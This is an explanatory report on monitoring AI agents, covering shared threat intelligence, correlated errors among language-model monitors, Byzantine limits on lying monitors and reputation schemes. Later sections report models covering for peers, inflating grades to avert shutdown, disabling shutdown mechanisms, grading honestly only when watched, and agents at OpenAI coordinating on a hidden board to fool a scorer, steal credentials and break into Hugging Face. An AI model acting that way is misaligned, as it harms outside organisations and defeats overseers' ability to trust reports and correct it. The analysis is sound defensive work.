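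This resembles navies exchanging descriptions of an enemy's missiles more than ships exchanging radar measurements. The agreement seems to cover details of a known attacker, but the published descriptions don't mention a continuous exchange of weak signals about users who might be harmless. The forum keeps the scope narrow because it expects broad sharing to burden members with information of little value. This concern is reasonable because every new source brings more false alarms, but the narrow scope excludes the weak signals needed to recognise a divided attack.

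Companies also share information case by case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says that the company passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. By then Anthropic had identified and stopped the activity, so sharing the intelligence helps others recognise the same attacker but doesn't help anyone connect the first few pieces of an attack.

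In the United States, wider schemes are at an early stage. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a federal centre that shares information between government and companies and has begun collecting software vulnerabilities and deciding which to fix first. The government has ordered a separate AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February the official in charge knew of no completion date.

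*AI Integrity* (2026) notes that the planned centre would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, such as energy or transport, but not the companies that develop the most advanced models. It recommends including those companies. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

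### Privacy

Pooling means keeping records about many innocent people for long enough to notice a slow attack, and sharing those records creates some of the risk. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed 18 people who work with cyber threat intelligence. Fourteen thought AI could help find and remove private information before they shared a report, but just as many doubted that AI would do the sharing correctly, and twelve worried that it would break privacy or other rules.

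Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agents' records, with rules from the start on what to log, who can read it and how long to keep it. Monitors may also be able to work with much less than full transcripts. Magnet, for example, keeps only a row of yes-or-no marks for each user, but those marks are permanent, and harmless users will slowly collect them too.

Suppose an attack has five components, and an innocent programmer has a 1% chance each week of asking for any given one. The chance that the programmer's record contains all five is about 1% after a year and about 68% after five years. If each mark is deleted after three months, the chance at any one time falls to about 1 in 36,000. Deleting old marks therefore protects innocent users from false suspicion as well as protecting their privacy, but an attacker who waits three months between steps would escape.

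### Commercial secrecy

Even if companies keep their transcripts private and share only scores, the scores can reveal how a monitor works. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. In response, it has limited what members may do with shared information and set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

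The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) dismisses the legal worry as a myth, because US agencies have held for over two decades that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information does not break antitrust law. The real obstacle, it argues, is that government-run clearinghouses fail to provide useful information in time. But it is less clear that the agencies' position would protect two competitors who regularly exchanged information about their customers' behaviour.

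The companies might not have to exchange much. In the example of the attack divided between two companies, the second company needs only the number 27 from the first. It has to trust that number, and both companies have to know they mean the same user. They could check this by comparing scrambled versions of email addresses or payment details, using cryptographic methods that reveal only the matches.

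### Wrongful linking

An attacker can open accounts with different details, so a company may have to link them by behaviour, which is much less reliable. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of attempts to copy an AI model by querying it through many accounts, describes an easy case and a hard one. In the easy case, Anthropic found a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts, which could be linked because they all used the same fixed prompt. In the hard case, a reseller passed on almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six requests per account per day. A monitor that reads only the requests cannot distinguish a reseller's traffic from that of ordinary users if both have the same pattern.

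The study also considers an active test, in which the company slows down a group of suspicious accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts, as it would if one operator controlled them all. But many honest teams use software that switches to a backup account when the first one is slow, and such a team set off the test 82–98% of the time. The test may have correctly identified a common operator, but having several accounts is not evidence of wrongdoing.

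Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that pooling can stop divided tasks only if a service can tell which requests belong together, and that stronger identity checks make the service less private and harder to access.

A company can limit the damage from wrong links by treating any link as grounds for a review, not a ban. The reviewer should first check whether the linked accounts have the same operator, and only then whether their combined activity is harmful. In the case of the five colleagues, the review would end at the first check. If an attack is moving too fast for this, the company could pause only the action that would complete it, such as sending data out of a system, and leave the accounts open while someone checks the link.

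## Monitors that make the same mistakes: studies of language models

Ten copies of the same language model checking an AI agent's action have the same training and read the same transcript, so if one mistakes a theft for routine maintenance, the others probably will too. Radars on different ships have less in common because they differ in position, frequency and viewing angle.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one monitor may give the same transcript slightly different scores each time it runs. Running ten copies and averaging their scores reduces this variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

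### The effective number of monitors

Correlated errors are mistakes that different monitors tend to make on the same cases. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 if the monitors err independently and 1 if they always err together. If a company averages the scores of *n* monitors, and each score has an error variance of σ², the variance of the average is

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* independent monitors would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent monitors that would do as well:

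effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twenty monitors with a correlation of 0.3 therefore count as about three. However many the company adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Monitors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that all monitors' errors have the same variance, that every pair of monitors has the same error correlation, and that the company takes a simple average. It describes how much that average varies, not how often the company decides correctly. If the company acts whenever any monitor raises an alert, it needs to know how often all of them miss the same action, which can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs alone.

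Suppose three monitors each miss two of four harmful actions, and every pair misses exactly one action in common. The correlation between each pair is then zero, so the formula gives a count of three full monitors. The count is the same whether all three miss the same action, which then goes undetected, or each pair misses a different one, in which case at least one monitor catches each action.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap among 67 models on a set of 330 maths problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

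### Shared errors in language models

Two papers from 2025 found that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

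Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

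Monitors that choose only between "harmful" and "harmless" give the same wrong answer whenever they are wrong about the same case, so the question is whether they are wrong about the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation where the models erred independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time.

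Some of this overlap might arise because the models read ambiguous sentences the same way, while most people read them differently. But the effective number was no higher in a second test, where each question had a fixed answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Five small open models, each with two different prompts, were less accurate but shared fewer of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even more overlap when three older models forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

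| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three forecasting models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

None of these tests involved watching an AI agent for harm, and the correlation varies a good deal between tasks, so a company would have to measure it for its own monitors. Still, it would be surprising if models that share so many errors on all these tasks made independent errors when reading transcripts.

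### Models that judge their own work

Shared errors also make a model a poor judge of similar models. If a judge makes the same mistake as another model, it will mark that model's wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' tests, one judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after adjusting for accuracy.

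A model can also judge an action more leniently because it has just taken it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had acted. In one coding test, a model had a 99% chance of rating a working piece of code above a faulty one in a new conversation, but only an 89–92% chance when rating code it had just written. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

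A separate monitor that reads the transcript afresh largely avoids this problem. It takes somewhat more computing than asking the model a follow-up question, which can reuse work the model has already done on the conversation. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers may miss the bias if they test a monitor only on actions by other models.

The evidence that models prefer writing because it is their own is weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes part of the reported preference to judges being unsure on hard questions and choosing more or less at random. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found a preference after adjusting for how familiar the text looked to the judge, and the preference was stronger when the judge recognised its own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sums up the research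 as showing a small effect that varies between models and comes largely from style. One study it cites found that eight of twenty judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

### Making monitors differ

Giving each copy of a model a different prompt is the easiest remedy, but it has almost no effect. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the options, the effective number stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

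Using models from different families, as Anderson recommends, seems to help only a little with ordinary mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's (0.40). The stronger reason to use a different family is that Anderson expects copies of one model to go wrong together when something in their shared surroundings triggers it. Using more families also means that the company has to send its transcripts to more suppliers or run the extra models itself.

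Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a leading model and a small open one averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Small models are cheap to run, but they make more mistakes. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%). On another set, built for safety training, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

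Monitors can also read different evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) divided twelve small monitors among three independent records of each payment. Requiring approval from readers of at least two records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at equal safety. This works only where independent records exist. A monitor can check an invoice against the supplier's account details, but there may be no second record of why an agent edited a file. A monitor that reads only part of the evidence is also less likely to connect the permission, the folder and the upload in the shared codebase.

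A different monitoring method may miss different things. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes using probes, which need little compute, as first filters for a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which this combination performed almost as well as the language model alone, while using little more compute than the probe. It also cites a study in which probes did better than language models against requests written in cipher.

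But using the probe as a first filter saves money without adding coverage, because the language model never reads the cases that the probe misses. To benefit from the differences between the two, the company has to let either one raise an alert, which means paying to run both on every action. The company also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

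People probably make the same mistakes less often than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human judgements on the sentence test were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, though this may be too high because a human majority also defined the correct answers. Human time is expensive, so it may be best spent finding out which mistakes the monitors share. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted answers to choose a way of combining the votes. The two reviewers at the company with twenty coding agents would need more than three days to produce that many, at thirty proper investigations a day between them.

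The company would learn little about missed harm from a random sample of that size. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged actions is harmful, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including a harmful one. The company would need to add planted harmful actions, but these reveal only the shared mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

### How much an extra layer adds

Layered defence, also called defence in depth, relies on several imperfect safeguards in the hope that they won't all fail at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under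 the same conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar worry about using related models to write, defend and test software, since the models may all overlook the same flaw.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million random inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

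Combining the programs still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

Those inputs were random, though, and an attacker would look for the ones that cause a shared failure. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss

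0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%

An attacker who has copies of both monitors can search in private for an action that both miss and then use it, so the second monitor only makes the search longer. Against such an attacker, the company may do better to spend its money on one monitor that is much harder to fool.

An attacker who has to experiment on the live system is in a weaker position, because every failed attempt raises an alert. If they chose actions at random, they would need an average of five attempts to get past one monitor. Getting past two would take about eight if the monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.5, and 25 if they were independent. A second monitor therefore gives the company more chances to stop the attacker even if its misses partly overlap with the first's, provided someone investigates the alerts.

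Correlated errors also make human review less effective. With two independent monitors per agent, reviewers at the company with twenty coding agents could start with the actions that both had flagged, and had a 34% chance of catching a harmful action. If the monitors' misses and false alarms both have a correlation of 0.5, the two monitors agree on about 41 false alarms a day instead of fewer than two, which is more than the reviewers can handle. Their chance of catching a harmful action falls to about 27%, still above the 19% they had with one monitor.

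## Sensors that lie: how many false reports a pooled decision can bear

An attacker who takes over a monitor can make it report anything, whereas monitors that only share a blind spot still report what they find. An agent that reviews other agents' work may also cover for one of them. Engineers have studied false reports like these since about 1980, first in groups of computers and later in networks of sensors. They have found limits on how many members of a pool can deliberately send false reports before its decisions become unreliable.

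### Generals who cannot agree

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some are traitors, who can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". When a commander sends an order, all loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent.

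With three generals, a single traitor can prevent the two loyal ones from acting together. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims that the commander said "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to obey and attack. But if the commander is the traitor and did give two different orders, the other lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

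A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is lying, the two loyal ones still have two correct versions each. If the commander is lying, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision. A group needs at least 3*m* + 1 generals to cope with *m* traitors, so twenty monitors could cope with six. The number of messages grows quickly, from nine for four generals and one traitor to 156 for seven generals and two traitors.

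The limit applies to unsigned messages, which a traitor can misquote. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, a lieutenant who claims he was ordered to retreat must show the signed order, and the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

Ships in the Cooperative Engagement Capability are in a similar position to the generals because each builds its own picture from what the others send. A captured ship could in principle send different measurements to different ships, and their pictures would then no longer match.

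The theorem is about agreement, and loyal generals can agree on a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues note that if the generals decide by majority vote, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That may matter little for generals, since neither plan is then clearly bad, but weak monitors are often divided about a real attack because many of them miss it.

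### Reporting to a trusted centre

A company can avoid the Byzantine generals problem by having all monitors report to one server that it controls. Monitors then can't send conflicting reports to different recipients, and they don't have to agree on anything. The server only has to work out whether an attack is happening, and false reports succeed if they make the reports as a whole useless for this.

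Suppose an honest monitor raises an alert with probability *D* during an attack and *F* otherwise. A fraction α of the monitors are liars, and the centre can't tell which. Each liar examines the evidence like any other monitor, then reports the opposite of what it finds. The chance that a randomly chosen report is an alert is

(1 − α)*D* + α(1 − *D*) during an attack

(1 − α)*F* + α(1 − *F*) otherwise

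The difference between the two is (1 − 2α)(*D* − *F*), which is zero when α = 1/2. Alerts are then equally common with and without an attack, so the centre cannot use them to detect one.

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) derives the same limit and calls a centre in this position "blind". If more than half the monitors lie, reversing every reading would backfire, because a centre that knew this could reverse the reports again. The liars then do best to reverse only some of their readings, about 83% each if 60% of monitors are liars.

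Lying monitors do a lot of damage even when their share is below the limit. Suppose honest monitors catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 10% of harmless cases. If a quarter of all monitors reverse their readings, 65% of reports are alerts when there is an attack and 30% are alerts when there isn't. The centre then needs roughly seven times as many reports to be as reliable as it would be if every monitor were honest.

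### Liars that know the truth

A captured radar has to detect a missile before it can lie about it. If it misses the missile and reports the opposite of its reading, it raises a correct alert by accident. A liar that knows the truth doesn't make this mistake. It stays silent during every attack and raises an alert whenever there is none, so the chance that a random report is an alert becomes

(1 − α)*D* during an attack

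(1 − α)*F* + α otherwise

These are equal when (1 − α)(*D* − *F*) = α, which gives

α = (*D* − *F*) / (1 + *D* − *F*)

The table shows what share of sensors must give false reports to make the pooled reports useless. The second row describes the coding agents' monitors from earlier sections when there is a clear sign of harm.

| Attacks caught by an honest monitor | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | Limit if liars reverse their own readings | Limit if liars know the truth |
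|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 48% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 23% |

Both limits agree with the research on sensors. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015) is a survey of work on radios that jointly check whether a licensed channel is free. It gives a general formula:

α = (*D* − *F*) / ((*D* − *F*) + (*D*′ − *F*′))

Here *D*′ and *F*′ describe how well the liars can detect an attack. If they detect attacks as well as honest members do, the limit is one half. If they are always right, *D*′ is 1 and *F*′ is 0, which gives the second limit. Marano, Matta and Tong studied this second case in 2009. Kailkhura and colleagues consider it unrealistic for sensors but useful for finding the worst case.

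Lying sensors can get closer to the worst case by sharing their readings. Suppose every sensor catches 40% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. If the liars work in groups of five and assume an attack when at least two of the five detect one, they recognise 66% of attacks and mistake 8% of harmless cases for attacks. The limit on the share of sensors that can lie then falls from 50% to 34%.

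For AI agents, the worst case is realistic. An agent that helps another to steal data knows that the theft is happening, even if the honest monitors can barely detect it. If it also reviews the other agent's work, it can lie with complete accuracy. In a group of twenty reviewers, about nine such liars would make the reports useless if the honest reviewers are strong, but about five would be enough if they are weak. (A colluding agent still has to guess about harm that its own group didn't cause.)

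Adding monitors of the same quality doesn't raise the limit unless it lowers the share of liars. Better monitors raise it, and so does sharing full scores instead of verdicts. If the monitors in the second row of the table sent their full scores, they could tolerate up to 41% liars instead of 31%.

The share of false reports can also jump. If an attacker finds a way to control one AI model, every monitor that runs on that model may start reporting falsely at once. Suppose a company divides its monitors equally among several model families and wants the reports to remain useful if one family is compromised. It needs at least three families if it uses the strong monitors in the first row, and at least five if it uses the weak ones in the last row. Four would be too few for the weak monitors because one compromised family would make up 25% of the pool.

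### Silence and false accusation

AI models have already covered for one another in experiments. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models grading other models sometimes inflated the scores of poor performers to keep them above the shutdown threshold, though nothing in the prompt asked them to protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a conference paper, found that all eight models tested acted to protect other models, for example by deliberately introducing errors into their responses or disabling shutdown processes.

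A liar may instead falsely accuse honest agents, which may get them shut down or keep the reviewers busy. Reviewers at the company with twenty coding agents had a 37% chance of reaching a harmful action by picking alerts at random. If one corrupted monitor adds 80 invented alerts to the day's 81, that chance falls to 19%.

Liars can also accuse honest monitors of being unreliable. If six of twenty monitors (30%) are liars and they get six honest ones removed from the pool, their share rises to 43%, above the 41% limit for strong monitors.

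The number of alerts a company requires before it acts determines whether dishonest monitors can more easily raise a false alarm or hide a real problem. The table assumes twenty monitors and, for simplicity, that the honest ones are always right.

| Alerts needed to stop an agent | Silent liars needed to protect a harmful agent | False accusers needed to stop an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
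| 5 | 16 | 5 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

The last two columns always add up to 21, so a rule that protects better against silence protects less well against accusation. A company could require few alerts for a step it can easily reverse, such as a short pause, and more for deleting an agent's work.

Lying monitors can reach the limits in the previous section only if they both raise false alerts and stay silent during attacks. If 40% of strong monitors never raise an alert, 48% of all monitors still raise one during an attack, compared with 6% when there is no attack. A centre that allows for silent monitors can easily tell these apart, but one that waits for a majority of monitors to raise an alert will usually miss the attack.

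*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested false accusation in a game where language-model agents decide whether to cooperate with each other, partly based on gossip. Two attackers always cheated, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the honest agents still did better than the attackers, because the more capable models compared public reports and discounted the invented criticism. But the attackers' constant cheating gave the others plenty of evidence against them, and a colluding agent that behaved well most of the time would be harder to expose.

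### Signed logs and records that agents cannot write

A signature proves who sent a report and that nobody has changed it since. A lying monitor therefore can't forge another monitor's report, or tell two recipients different things and later deny it. Numbering the entries in a log also makes missing ones visible. But a lying monitor can still sign a false report, so signatures don't raise the limits of 41% and 23%. They also fail if an attacker steals the signing key.

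The company can rely less on what agents report by keeping records that no agent can write to. If an agent copies a customer database, the database server can log the copy, whatever the agent or its reviewers report. If a reviewer then calls the session harmless, its report contradicts a record it can't alter.

Such a record shows what an agent did but often not why. A copied database looks the same in the server's log whether the agent was stealing it or making a routine backup. The company also has to make sure that the agents can't alter the record. Fortune reports that models in the shutdown experiments tampered with configuration files to disable the shutdown mechanism, so a logging system that an agent can reconfigure offers little protection.

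The central server needs the same protection, since the limits assume that it is honest. A company that controls all its agents can arrange this. Under the federated governance that Reid and colleagues describe, no member organisation controls all the agents, so the members would have to trust whoever runs the server, or exchange signed reports and each work out the result.

### Reputation

A centre that handles many cases can learn which members tend to send false reports. In sensor networks, the centre often counts how many of each member's reports disagree with its own final decisions, then removes the members that disagree most or gives them less weight. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, giving each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1 that the system learns over successive tasks.

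Liars can respond by lying less often. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) describes an earlier finding that lying constantly is not the best strategy, because it makes a liar easy to isolate. The 2015 survey of radio networks describes some attackers that estimate how suspicious they look and report honestly until the suspicion fades.

A good record can also protect a liar for a long time. One common method, Beta reputation, estimates a member's reliability as

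(good reports + 1) / (good reports + bad reports + 2)

A monitor with 100 good reports and no bad ones scores 99%. After ten false reports in a row, it still scores 90%. Giving more weight to recent reports makes the score fall faster, but an attacker may need only one false report.

Reputation also depends on the centre being right most of the time. If liars control its decisions, honest monitors lose reputation for disagreeing with those decisions. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2010) therefore concludes that above a certain share of liars, no reputation scheme helps. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) mentions a scheme that works even when most members are liars, but that scheme needs a very long record. A company may never get one, because it changes its models often and real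 attacks are rare.

### Medians and spot checks

A simple average gives one liar a lot of influence. Suppose ten monitors score an action from 0 to 100 for suspicion. Nine honest monitors give it a 3 and a liar gives it 100. The average is about 13, while the median, the middle value, is still 3. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) shows that when sensors average their readings, liars will report extreme values to dominate the result. Capping each report or discarding the highest and lowest scores has a similar effect to using the median.

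But these methods treat a lone correct report like a lone false one. If only one monitor can see a problem, an average dilutes its high score and a median ignores it, so a company shouldn't simply discard the outlying score. It could ask the monitor for the evidence behind the score and have someone check it. That takes reviewers' time, which whoever sends false reports may be trying to use up.

Spot checks compare some reports with the truth. Suppose a person re-examines a random 5% of the actions that a monitor has called harmless, and always recognises a lie. A monitor that lies once has a 95% chance of going undetected, but after 45 lies that chance falls to about 10%. Spot checks are therefore good at finding monitors that lie often but poor at catching a single lie about something important, so the company should check a much larger share of the reports on its most sensitive systems.

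The monitor must not be able to tell when a check is coming. Fortune reports that some models graded their peers accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. Similarly, a monitor that recognises planted attacks as tests could report more accurately on them than on real cases. Re-examining a random sample of real cases after the monitor has reported avoids this problem.

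### Groups of language models with faulty members

Some experiments appear to beat the limit of one half. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested groups of seven language models in which six were "malicious". Each agent adopted the answer of any more confident neighbour, and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence. The group was right every time when a probe measured confidence from a model's internal activity. When the agents stated their own confidence, the group was right on 90–100% of maths questions but only 20–40% of safety questions.

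These results don't contradict the theoretical limit of one half, which applies when the centre can't tell liars from honest members. Here the malicious agents were weaker models that made mistakes, and their low confidence distinguished them from the honest ones. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong.

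In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) put one lying agent in a group of seven, gave it wrong answers from a weak model and had it report full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%. Confidence read from an agent's internal activity would be harder to fake, but reading it requires access to every agent's model.

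They then had each agent score the others' answers itself, discard up to three that scored worse than its own, and use the rest to improve its answer. Average accuracy stayed at about 69%. The method also worked with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on competition maths. With four honest agents and three liars, the honest agents' majority answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 10% when they relied on stated confidence. The honest agents had all been right before they heard from the liars, so the group would have done better without communicating.

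Checking takes more computing, with 91 model calls per question for seven agents over six rounds. It helps only if the agents can recognise a good answer, and Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. They also tested only one type of liar. Still, the result is a good argument for sharing evidence as well as verdicts. An agent can check a maths solution by reading it, but it needs the underlying record to check a report of "no harm found".

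Reputation alone did less well in tests with liars that first built up good records. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents looking for the centre of a circle. Seven answer correctly, but three liars with excellent records all give the same wrong answer. If each liar has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent, the wrong answer wins. The paper's system therefore adjusts an agent's reputation by the quality of its current answer, which a small language model helps to judge. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model.

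On a set of maths problems, Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack, including agents that first built up a reputation and then lied on every task. MiniRep was right 62.0% of the time under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best of the seven alternatives. It beat all of them in 84 of 112 combinations of attack and group. Without an attack it was right 66.8% of the time, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points. The limit on copies also depends on knowing which model each agent runs on, and an outside organisation's agent might misstate this.

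Language models also have trouble with the generals' original task of reaching agreement without a central coordinator. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of small models could settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. The task gave them no reason to prefer any particular number. Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and the success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. For the larger of the two models, merely mentioning that traitors might be present cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

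When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four real traitors to eight honest agents, the group usually ran out of time without agreeing and rarely settled on a bad value. If a harmful action can go ahead while AI monitors are undecided, a stalled decision could be as useful to an attacker as a wrong one. The generals' theorem assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly, which ordinary software does far more reliably than a language model in conversation. A company can therefore let the models judge the evidence, but have a fixed program collect their reports, count them and apply a default, such as a pause, if too few arrive in time.

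## Agents that coordinated without permission: two incidents of 2026

The language models that Berdoz and colleagues tested often failed to agree on a number when asked to. In July 2026, however, AI agents in two evaluations cooperated without being asked, and both groups acted against outside organisations. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents organised themselves through a hidden message board. At the UK AI Security Institute, a few agents reused accounts that another agent had left online.

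### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet.

The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model known for its persistence, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

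The agents came into contact because they all installed software from the same internal store. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no access to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks searched the store for another way to get the flag, noticed traces of other agents, and began leaving messages there. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

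The agents shared tools, stolen credentials and ideas for cheating. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Much of their later work aimed to fool that scorer. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. Other agents hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

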